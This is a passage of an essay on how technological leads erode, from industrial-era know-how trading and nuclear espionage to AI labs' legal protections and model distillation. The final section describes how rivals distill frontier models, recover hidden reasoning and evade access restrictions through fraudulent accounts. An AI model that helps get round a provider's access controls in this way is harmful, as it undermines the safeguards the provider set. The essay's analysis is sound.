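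Von Hippel explains this with a simple model. Let *R* be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how it has shared with a rival, and Δ*R* the extra it would earn by keeping it secret. Two firms start with one piece each. If they trade, each earns 2*R*, and if they don't, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. A firm can earn more in a single deal by taking the rival's know-how and giving nothing back, but the rival will then refuse to deal again. Over many deals, trading earns more than not trading if *R* is greater than Δ*R*. If *R* is $10,000 and Δ*R* is $3,000, each firm earns $20,000 by trading and $13,000 by not trading. If Δ*R* is $15,000 instead, each firm earns $25,000 by not trading, which is more than the $20,000 from trading.

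Most know-how is worth trading with rivals because a competent engineer could eventually work it out independently. Trading makes less sense when rivals have little time to do that. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged information freely with rivals, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once one of the firms had won it.

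Engineers also sometimes give away valuable knowledge by mistake. One steel minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because only it could roll a particular shape, at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

This kind of trade keeps firms of similar ability close together. It does little for a follower with nothing to offer, and a leader far ahead has little reason to take part. Quanex, the one company that refused to trade, said it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed.

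### Why inventors sometimes share with everyone

Some inventors share their improvements without asking for anything specific in return. The economic historian Robert Allen called this collective invention. He found that builders of iron furnaces in the Cleveland district of England openly reported their designs and results between 1850 and 1875. Von Hippel suspected that the builders published only what had already lost its value and traded the rest.

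*Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2019) offers another explanation, which applies while a new technology still competes with an older one. Suppose handloom weavers can make a yard of cloth for 30 cents and power looms can make it for 20, but there are too few power looms to meet demand. The handloom weavers' costs then keep the price near 30 cents. A mill owner who shows a competitor a better power loom raises the competitor's profit without reducing his own. Once power looms have replaced handlooms and anyone can build more of them, competition drives the price towards 20 cents, and mill owners have a reason to hide their improvements.

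William Gilmour, a mechanic who had worked with textile equipment in Scotland, reached New England in 1815 and had a power loom running by 1817. He didn't patent it, and he charged a fellow mechanic only ten dollars for the drawings. By 1835 a yard of coarse cloth took 8.3 minutes of labour at one leading mill, compared with about 40 on a handloom. Power looms had replaced handlooms for coarse cloth by 1833, and the open sharing of designs seems to have ended soon afterwards. Inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

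The shared drawings were of limited use because few people could build or run the machines. Gilmour could not get his own loom to work until a weaver who had used English looms showed him how. In the early years, almost no mill survived without its own machine shop or close ties to one.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines and skills

When Gilmour left Scotland, British law still forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Parliament had begun to restrict exports of textile machinery in 1695, and in 1719 it banned craftsmen from taking their trades abroad. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, lists the laws that followed, which by 1786 covered tools for the textile and metal trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. A law of 1799 extended the penalties to anyone who enticed coal miners to emigrate.

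A great deal of British technical knowledge still got out. John Holker, born near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he obtained samples of English tools and products and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France. Bensimon (2023) estimates in *Artisans Abroad* that about 1,000 engineers and artisans crossed the Channel in the eighteenth century.

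Samuel Slater took cotton spinning to the United States. He had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and he sailed in 1789 without drawings or models. The merchant Moses Brown had already acquired copies of Arkwright's machines in Rhode Island but had no one who knew how to make them work properly. Slater rebuilt the machinery with the help of local craftsmen and had a mill running by the end of 1790. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about 19 years behind.

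The authorities could not check everyone who boarded a ship. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who took his tools to Boston, recalled in a letter of January 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he could have left England without taking a false oath. He answered with a line from a satirical poem, "He that imposes an oath makes it". Machines were harder to hide than skills, but smugglers loaded heavy ones at major ports and could buy insurance, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research.

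Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Between those dates, a mechanic could legally leave Britain and build abroad a machine he could not legally export. Jeremy concludes that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that many British industrialists had opposed it, partly because it lost them customers and partly because it encouraged other countries to build their own machines.

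Despite these leaks, Britain kept a long lead in some industries. In 1817 the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud visited the largest ironworks in Britain, in South Wales, where the owners let him see each stage of production. Bensimon estimates that British iron technology was then about 35 years ahead of French. The bans can't explain much of that lead, since Dufaud could tour the works. French iron makers still lacked steam power and workers who knew the new methods, and they later hired Welsh ironworkers at high wages.

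### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, protected its knowledge far more thoroughly. Its director, General Leslie Groves, divided the work into compartments so that most people knew only what their own job required. Tens of thousands of people worked at the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but few knew what they were making. The scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos spoke more freely among themselves because they had to solve problems together. The project's two most important spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, worked there.

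Fuchs was a German communist who fled the Nazis to Britain and joined its nuclear research before moving to the American project. Hall was a 19-year-old physicist when he offered to help the Soviet Union in 1944, so that a country with the bomb could not blackmail it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on several histories of the period, estimates that less than 0.1 percent of employees spied for the Soviet Union. Together, the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

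Groves concentrated on preventing careless talk and hiding the project's cost from Congress, and worried less about disloyal staff. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but were hostile to each other. The project also needed the best scientists it could find, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. British and American intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. The US government never prosecuted Hall, because doing so would have revealed that it could read the cables.

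Moscow received the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until a chain reaction begins, from two spies. The second copy was valuable because it made it less likely that the design was an American deception, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The design also helped them cope with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western allies had tried to buy up worldwide. The Soviet Union's ore was good enough for making plutonium, but the simpler bomb used on Hiroshima needed enriched uranium, and producing that from the same ore would have been slower and more expensive.

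The Americans also published a good deal. Five days after Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves believed it left out the technical secrets that mattered. But Soviet engineers could learn from it roughly which methods might work and which problems they would have to solve. Groves's critics thought this information was useful, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks they were mostly right.

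On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb, four years after the original. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. By that estimate, spying shortened the delay from six or seven years to four. Holloway also pointed out that Soviet scientists could use the stolen information only because they were so advanced themselves.

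Gordin is less sure that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked what they received. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. Holloway's estimate is a historian's judgement rather than a calculation, but it is more plausible than the Los Alamos veteran's upper guess of twenty years. The Soviet Union tested an improved bomb of its own design in 1951, though its designers had already learned from the American one.

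Even two or three years could matter. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but he backed one in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

### Stealth fighters and the limits of copying

Copying has worked much less well for advanced military aircraft. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*, asked why China had not caught up with American weapons despite years of spying and reverse engineering. They compared China's efforts with Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain completed in 1906 that made all others obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22 did in 2005, and in the Gillis' view it still fell well short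 of the American aircraft.

They attribute the difference to complexity. German shipyards before the First World War could draw on skills from the country's existing steel and engineering industries. A stealth fighter combines a huge number of parts made to very fine tolerances, and a change to one can spoil the performance of others. Much of the knowledge of how to make the parts work together is tacit and spread among experienced teams at many specialised companies, so a thief can't find it all in one set of files.

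Copying an aircraft was easier when aircraft were simpler. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart, and in 1947 they flew a copy. Modern jet engines have proved much harder to copy. China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s and had Russian engines to examine from the 1990s, but its early J-20 fighters flew with Russian engines. An engineer who cuts open a turbine blade can measure its shape and analyse the metal, but can't learn from this how the manufacturer cast it to survive gas hotter than its own melting point, or how it avoided flaws in thousands of others.

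The Gillis' case is stronger for engines than for fighters as a whole. China eventually fielded a stealth fighter, and outsiders cannot compare its performance very precisely with the F-22's. A somewhat worse aircraft may also be good enough, especially if a country builds many of them.

### Which of these conditions apply to AI

The follower's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as the leader's secrecy. Soviet physicists made good use of what spies sent them, while French ironmasters remained decades behind their foreign rivals even though they could visit the rivals' works. AI companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are more like the Soviet physicists. They already train large models similar to the leaders', so they can test a leaked method soon after hearing of it.

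AI companies are also more exposed than the Manhattan Project was. Their staff can move to a competitor, and private employers have nothing like the government's system of security clearances. People who face milder penalties than a wartime traitor may be willing to spy for money. Ideology can still play a part, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that nationalism or a belief in open software might motivate some people.

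Rivals are likely to trade less knowledge as the stakes rise. AI laboratories once published most of their methods, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe the model's design or training. Von Hippel's model predicts this, because exclusive knowledge becomes more valuable as competition for customers intensifies. Followers have more reason to keep publishing, since they have less to lose and publishing can attract staff and users.

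Unlike everything else in this history, a stolen AI model is a perfect copy. A rival with stolen plans for a jet engine still has years of work to do, whereas a thief with enough chips can run stolen weights at once. Tacit knowledge matters again when the thief wants to build a better model. Spies can't easily pass on a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying, which the same article suggests is an important form of tacit knowledge in AI.

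Stolen ideas would help a follower more if AI progress comes from new insights, because a few pages could then save years of work. If progress comes mainly from training larger models by known methods, there may be no single secret as valuable as the design of the plutonium bomb, though details about data and engineering could still save a follower a lot of trouble. Leaked methods can also weaken controls on hardware. The plutonium design let Soviet engineers work with the ore they had, and a method that gets more out of older chips could help a country that cannot buy the best ones.

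Mansfield's figure of about a year is a reasonable first guess for how long methods take to spread, though the true figure may be lower because followers are skilled and can test ideas quickly in software. Making advanced chips looks more like making jet engines. It depends on know-how spread across many specialised suppliers, and a rival can own thousands of finished chips without learning how to make them.

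## How far patents, trade secrets and copyright protect a lead

A rival that has learned how an innovation works still has to pay to copy it. In a study published in 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured that cost for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. The costs covered the work from the first research to building a plant and starting sales.

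Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators on average spent 65 percent as much as innovators and took 70 percent as long. For about half of the products, however, imitators spent either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much. For one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that rivals lacked and that no patent revealed.

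At these ratios, an innovator can still have a substantial lead. If a product takes two years to develop and a rival starts copying it on launch day, the copy arrives about 17 months later. But Mansfield later found in a survey that rivals usually hear of a project well before launch, which lets many of them start sooner.

Patents added little to the cost of imitating most products. The firms estimated a median increase of 11 percent, which would take a typical copy from 65 percent of the original cost to about 72 percent. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, lists 33 products and shows that a patent added less than 20 percent for 23 of them and at least doubled the cost for six. Within four years of launch, rivals had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products. For two unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made copying cheaper by requiring them to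 disclose what they were keeping secret.

### What firms rely on instead

Two large surveys asked American research managers what protects an innovation. In the Yale survey (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), 650 managers in 130 lines of business rated each means of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, 2000) reports the Carnegie Mellon survey, which asked 1,478 research laboratories in 1994 for the share of their innovations that each means had protected effectively.

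| Means of protection | Yale, processes (1–7) | Yale, products (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, processes | Carnegie Mellon, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 3.5 | 4.3 | 23% | 35% |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 | 38% | 53% |
| Learning by doing | 5.0 | 5.1 | – | – |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 | 31% | 43% |
| Manufacturing capability | – | – | 43% | 46% |

Patents ranked last or nearly last in both surveys. The main change was in secrecy for products, which ranked last in the Yale survey and close to the top a decade later. Lead time rated well in both, but it helps a leader only while the lead lasts, and the ratings don't show how to prolong it.

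The industries closest to AI rated patents low. Computer makers gave them 3.3 for processes and 3.4 for products, and semiconductor firms gave them 3.2 and 4.5. The full paper, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, reports that the most common complaint was that competitors could "invent around" a patent by reaching the same result another way. Managers said they learned most about rivals' technology by doing their own research. They thought only three to five firms in a typical industry could duplicate a major innovation. That resembles the frontier of AI, where few companies can train the largest models and those few can follow one another closely.

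Drugs are the main exception. Drug makers rated product patents at 6.5, and in Mansfield's sample a patent raised the cost of imitating a drug by about 30 percent, against about 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Levin and colleagues attribute this to chemistry, because a drug company can show that its molecule is new and a court can check whether a rival's molecule is identical. It is much harder to decide whether two components of complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. Patent protection also matters more for drugs because, without it, a competitor could often work out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply.

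Both surveys are old, and the Yale sample left out firms without publicly traded securities. Levin and colleagues thought patents might matter more to start-ups, which may have little else to sell. Still, patents protect molecules better than they protect components of complicated machines, and a training method for a language model looks much more like such a component.

### Patents on training methods

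A patent gives its owner up to 20 years of exclusive use, but the application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The American patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. A laboratory that patented its best methods would therefore be teaching them to its competitors, including those in countries where the patent has no force. For example, an American patent does not stop a company in Beijing from using the patented methods to train a model there.

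Infringement is also hard to detect. Mansfield found that firms hesitated to send new processes abroad because they could rarely tell whether a foreign company was copying one illegally, whereas they could buy and inspect a copied product. Training methods are processes of this kind, since a rival runs them on its own servers and the finished model may show no trace of them.

American courts have also narrowed what software developers can patent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable, and in 2025 an appeals court rejected patents that merely applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data. An appeals court also ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, so a laboratory that automates its research may be unable to patent methods its AI finds without a significant human contribution.

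In 2019, Google obtained a US patent covering the transformer. Nearly all its competitors build on that design anyway, and Google has not publicly tried to stop them.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Trade secret law is a better fit for a laboratory than patent law, because it requires no disclosure and has no fixed term. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a secret can sue anyone who obtains it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading an employee to break a duty of confidence. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

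The act does not treat independent discovery or reverse engineering as improper. If two laboratories independently find the same way to stabilise a training run, the first has no claim against the second, however much the first spent. A competitor may also take apart any product it obtained lawfully. When Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3, it gave up any claim that they were secret.

Closed weights are probably the easiest thing for a laboratory to defend as a trade secret, since nobody will arrive at the same trillions of numbers independently. Copyright in them is less certain because copyright protects human expression, and although engineers choose the data and the design, an optimisation algorithm sets the numbers. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, someone posted them online. Meta tested the copyright question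 only indirectly, by sending notices to have copies taken down, but the file had already spread. Meta would have had a legal claim against the leaker, but the claim was of little use once thousands of people had the model.

### Copyright in answers, and terms of use

Copyright probably gives a company little protection against a rival that trains on its model's answers. In 2025 an American appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the US Copyright Office considers that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result. Even if an answer were copyrighted, the company might not own the copyright, because OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in outputs to their customers. Copyright also protects wording rather than skill, so the rival's model can learn to solve equations from a million worked answers without reproducing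 any of them.

The laboratories therefore rely on contracts. Their terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. These terms bind only those who accept them, so if a customer sells its conversations to a data broker, a developer who buys them from the broker is not bound. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct querying.

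A contract may be unenforceable even against those who accept it. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the social network X could not use its terms of service to stop a company from collecting public posts in which X owned no copyright, since that would let X create a private copyright system. A laboratory that restricts what people do with outputs it doesn't own could face the same objection.

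Trade secret law may offer some protection against distillation. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute between sellers of life insurance software, an appeals court held in 2020 that competitors who used a bot to collect millions of quotes from a public website might have acted improperly, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Distillation also collects many answers that are harmless individually but valuable together. But it is less clear which secret a distiller has taken, because a model writes each answer on request rather than drawing it from a fixed set of facts that its owner compiled.

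### The laboratories' awkward position

The same companies have argued in court that they may train on other people's books and articles without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use, meaning a use of copyrighted work that needs no licence. He did not excuse the pirated copies the company had kept in a central library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If laboratories may train on copyrighted books without permission, it is hard to see why a rival may not train on a model's answers, which the laboratory that built the model doesn't own.

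The laboratories reply that they object to how distillers get access to their models and what they do with it. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of opening fraudulent accounts and evading regional restrictions, neither of which is necessary to read a published book. Distillers then use a model's answers to build a substitute for it. The laboratories add that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against misuse.

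The point about access is sound, but it would not apply to a developer that bought conversations from a broker, and companies that downloaded pirated books are in a weak position to make it. A 2025 ruling in Delaware gives some support to the point about substitutes. A trial judge found that fair use did not protect a start-up that had used the publisher Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool, but Thomson Reuters owned those summaries. Many writers also complain that chatbots trained on their work compete with it, so a laboratory that wins this argument against distillers may strengthen the writers' case against itself. The argument about safeguards is the most consistent of the three, but it supports government action rather than a property right for the laboratory.

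### Staff who leave

Employees take much of a laboratory's knowledge with them when they leave, and in California an employer can do little to prevent this. The state has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival for a time after leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. He thought the law gave rise to the culture of moving between firms that the geographer AnnaLee Saxenian had credited for the Valley's success. Massachusetts enforced non-competes for a year or two, by which time much of what an engineer knew had lost its value. In California, an engineer could join a rival immediately. Every firm wanted to keep its own staff, but all of them gained from the knowledge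 that new hires brought from other firms. No firm would have given up its non-competes alone, and Gilson regarded the ban as a lucky accident that solved this problem for everyone.

Trade secret law still applied in California, but Gilson considered it a weak substitute for non-competes. An employer suing over a trade secret has to prove that someone took a particular secret, while an employer enforcing a non-compete only has to show where the person now works.

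Later research supports the first step of his argument fairly well. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 percent more often than the average in their sample. They found similar mobility in computer clusters elsewhere in California but not in the state's other industries, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. Michigan provided a cleaner test in 1985, when it began, apparently by accident, to allow non-competes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8 percent less often than inventors in comparable states.

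It is harder to show that mobility leads to more innovation. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei compared states that changed their rules on non-competes and found that stricter enforcement reduced patenting. But Jessica Jeffers found that established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when they could enforce non-competes, while fewer new firms entered. Both results suggest that non-competes would help a frontrunner keep its lead, partly by preventing its own engineers from founding competitors.

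The Federal Trade Commission issued a national ban on non-competes in 2024, but a judge in Texas struck it down that August before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal a year later. Laboratories outside California can therefore often still use non-competes. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to non-competes lasting up to a year. A year is longer than most estimates of China's lag.

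### Two cases over AI secrets

Courts have punished people for taking company files. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages about its AI supercomputers to a personal account, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files covered Google's chips and the software that coordinates them in training large models. While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own.

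In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand because they require no link to a foreign state. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

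Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports that on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

A criminal sentence in September 2026 for copying that began in May 2022 may deter the next engineer, but it comes too late to protect a lead of six or eight months. Civil courts can move faster. Waymo, Google's self-driving affiliate, sued Uber in February 2017 over files that an engineer had taken with him. Three months later it won an order keeping him away from the disputed technology, and Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. But Waymo had unusually good evidence, because the engineer had downloaded some 14,000 files before he left.

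Elon Musk's company xAI had a much weaker case when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached xAI staff and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

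xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer. Lin dismissed that too on June 15, this time for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential about its chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Lin reasoned in the ruling, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) describes.

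That distinction matters more to followers than Ding's conviction. A laboratory that hires a competitor's engineer and asks for no documents runs little legal risk, even if the engineer's memory of what failed saves the laboratory months. The former employer can rarely find out what the engineer says at the new job, and a court will not let it demand more evidence until it has some.

### Sanctions and distillation

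The American government can also act against foreign companies that American courts are unlikely to reach. On October 19, 2026, it sanctioned Ding's company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three funds or partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions are mild, because they bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds but do not freeze their assets.

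The US government has condemned distillation more strongly than it has acted against it in law. By August the White House had accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and had promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. This intelligence could help the companies recognise accounts that belong to the same campaign, whatever the courts decide about ownership. In September the American laboratories warned the authorities about more sophisticated campaigns. China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reports.

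The 2023 act might also apply to distillers, but only if the government treated what they learned from a model's answers as a stolen trade secret. Officials can do so without first persuading a jury. Sanctions would harm a developer that wants American investors and customers more than one that has neither, and they would not remove what a model has already learned.

### Whether weak protection is a bad thing

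Weak protection may be good for overall progress, even though each leader would prefer stronger protection. Levin and colleagues point out that firms often build on each other's advances, so strong rights over one step can hold up the next. They give the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s as an example of rapid progress that strict protection might have prevented. Kokotajlo's numerical example implies the same for AI, since every project in it had more to build on when all of them published.

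A 1956 antitrust settlement helped open the early semiconductor industry to more companies. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, agreed to license its existing patents to American companies free of charge, including those of Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that other companies then built on those patents about 17 percent more. The increase came mainly from other industries, where AT&T had less power to keep newcomers out than it did in telecommunications.

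Celera's contracts are a closer parallel to a laboratory's terms of use. Around 2000 the company sequenced human genes and sold the data under contracts that restricted how buyers could use it. The restrictions on each gene lapsed once the public Human Genome Project had sequenced it too, within about two years. Heidi Williams (2013) found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on the genes Celera had held, even though the restrictions were brief. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) found no such effect from patents on genes. One possible reason is that, unlike Celera's contracts, patents make their contents public.

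Firms often pay for research that rivals can copy, despite the common argument that nobody would. Outside the drug industry, the firms Mansfield surveyed said they would have introduced more than three-quarters of their patented innovations without a patent. AI companies have also spent enormous sums on models whose methods the law barely protects, presumably because they expect to earn enough while they are ahead. They might spend less if followers caught up too fast for a new model to earn back its training cost.

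Not everyone wants faster progress in AI. Weak intellectual property protection brings powerful systems sooner and gives more developers the means to build them.

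## What a rival gains by training on a leading model's answers

The law does little to stop distillation, so the threat to a leader depends mostly on how much a rival can learn from its model's answers. In 2026 American security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Several researchers who train models think this greatly overstates how much a rival gains from the answers.

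### From prompts to a trained student

A distiller starts with a collection of prompts, such as maths problems or faulty programs to fix. It sends them to the teacher model, saves the answers and usually throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student model on the rest, adjusting the student's parameters to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

Language models write one token at a time. If the prompt is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training reduces this loss:

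loss = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token given a 50 percent chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given a 90 percent chance adds only 0.11. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) studies students that also give more weight to the examples that help them most.

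The teacher's owner can use a richer signal. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 percent, "therefore" 30 percent and all other tokens 10 percent. The owner can train the student to match the whole distribution *q*, with this loss at each position:

loss = −Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. An outsider who sees only text learns only that the teacher wrote "so" this time. With unlimited answers to the same prompt, the average of the text-only loss would equal the full loss, so in principle the text contains the same information. But the outsider needs many samples to estimate the probabilities that the owner can read directly.

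In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation as training one model on the full probabilities another assigns to its possible outputs. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals can't do this with closed commercial models, which don't reveal enough of those probabilities. He prefers to call what rivals do training on synthetic data.

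### Why written reasoning is worth more than answers

Allouah and colleagues use a problem about a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months for nine years, or 999,000 miles in total. A student trained only on that total can reduce its loss by memorising it, which won't help with the next problem. If the teacher also shows that a year has three four-month periods, so the man drives 111,000 miles a year, and then multiplies by nine, the student can learn a method it can reuse. Written steps also let the student do a long calculation in small pieces instead of all at once.

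Leading companies therefore hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary. But when Allouah and colleagues trained student models on summaries from commercial models, the students still gained a useful amount of ability.

Rivals have also tried to recover a leading model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Reasoning recovered this way may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but a clear and correct explanation is still good training material.

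### Why copying is harder on long tasks

Small errors add up over a long task. A student model that gets 1 percent of steps wrong will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

That would matter less if the student could recover from its mistakes, but a strong teacher rarely makes the same ones, so its transcripts seldom show how to fix them. A student that stays lost after its first mistake gets an average of 37 of the 100 steps wrong, compared with one if it recovers at once every time. A student that notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten completes the task about 90 percent of the time.

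Reinforcement learning gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the student trains on its own attempts. It tries a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A distiller could instead ask the teacher to finish the student's partial attempts, but would then need new answers from the teacher every time the student changed.

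### What students have learned in experiments

Early results suggested that distillation copied style more than ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, largely from ChatGPT. Human raters thought that about 70 percent of these models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models barely improved on their base models, except at tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned to sound confident and well organised, which easily impressed raters who didn't check the facts.

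Imitation worked better once student models could learn from written reasoning. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the researchers made it reason for longer. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to use what it had already learned. The student models of 2023 were smaller and had learned less beforehand.

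In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning. It reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47 percent on the same contest, while an identical model that learned from R1's answers scored 73 percent. For a small model with a much stronger teacher, copying was both cheaper and better. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

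Hiding an agent's reasoning protects its owner less than one might expect, because rivals can still train their own agents on its visible actions. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. In the teacher role, the model sees extra information taken from a frontier model's behaviour, and in the student role it learns to do the task without that information. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this beat the usual method of training on the frontier model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. The improvement was 11.8 percent on a travel-planning test and 2 to 6 percent on two customer-service tests.

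Developers, including at least one American company, now also distill Chinese models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that its developers improved their model by using Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model to invent tasks and produce worked examples. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model.

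### How DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their models

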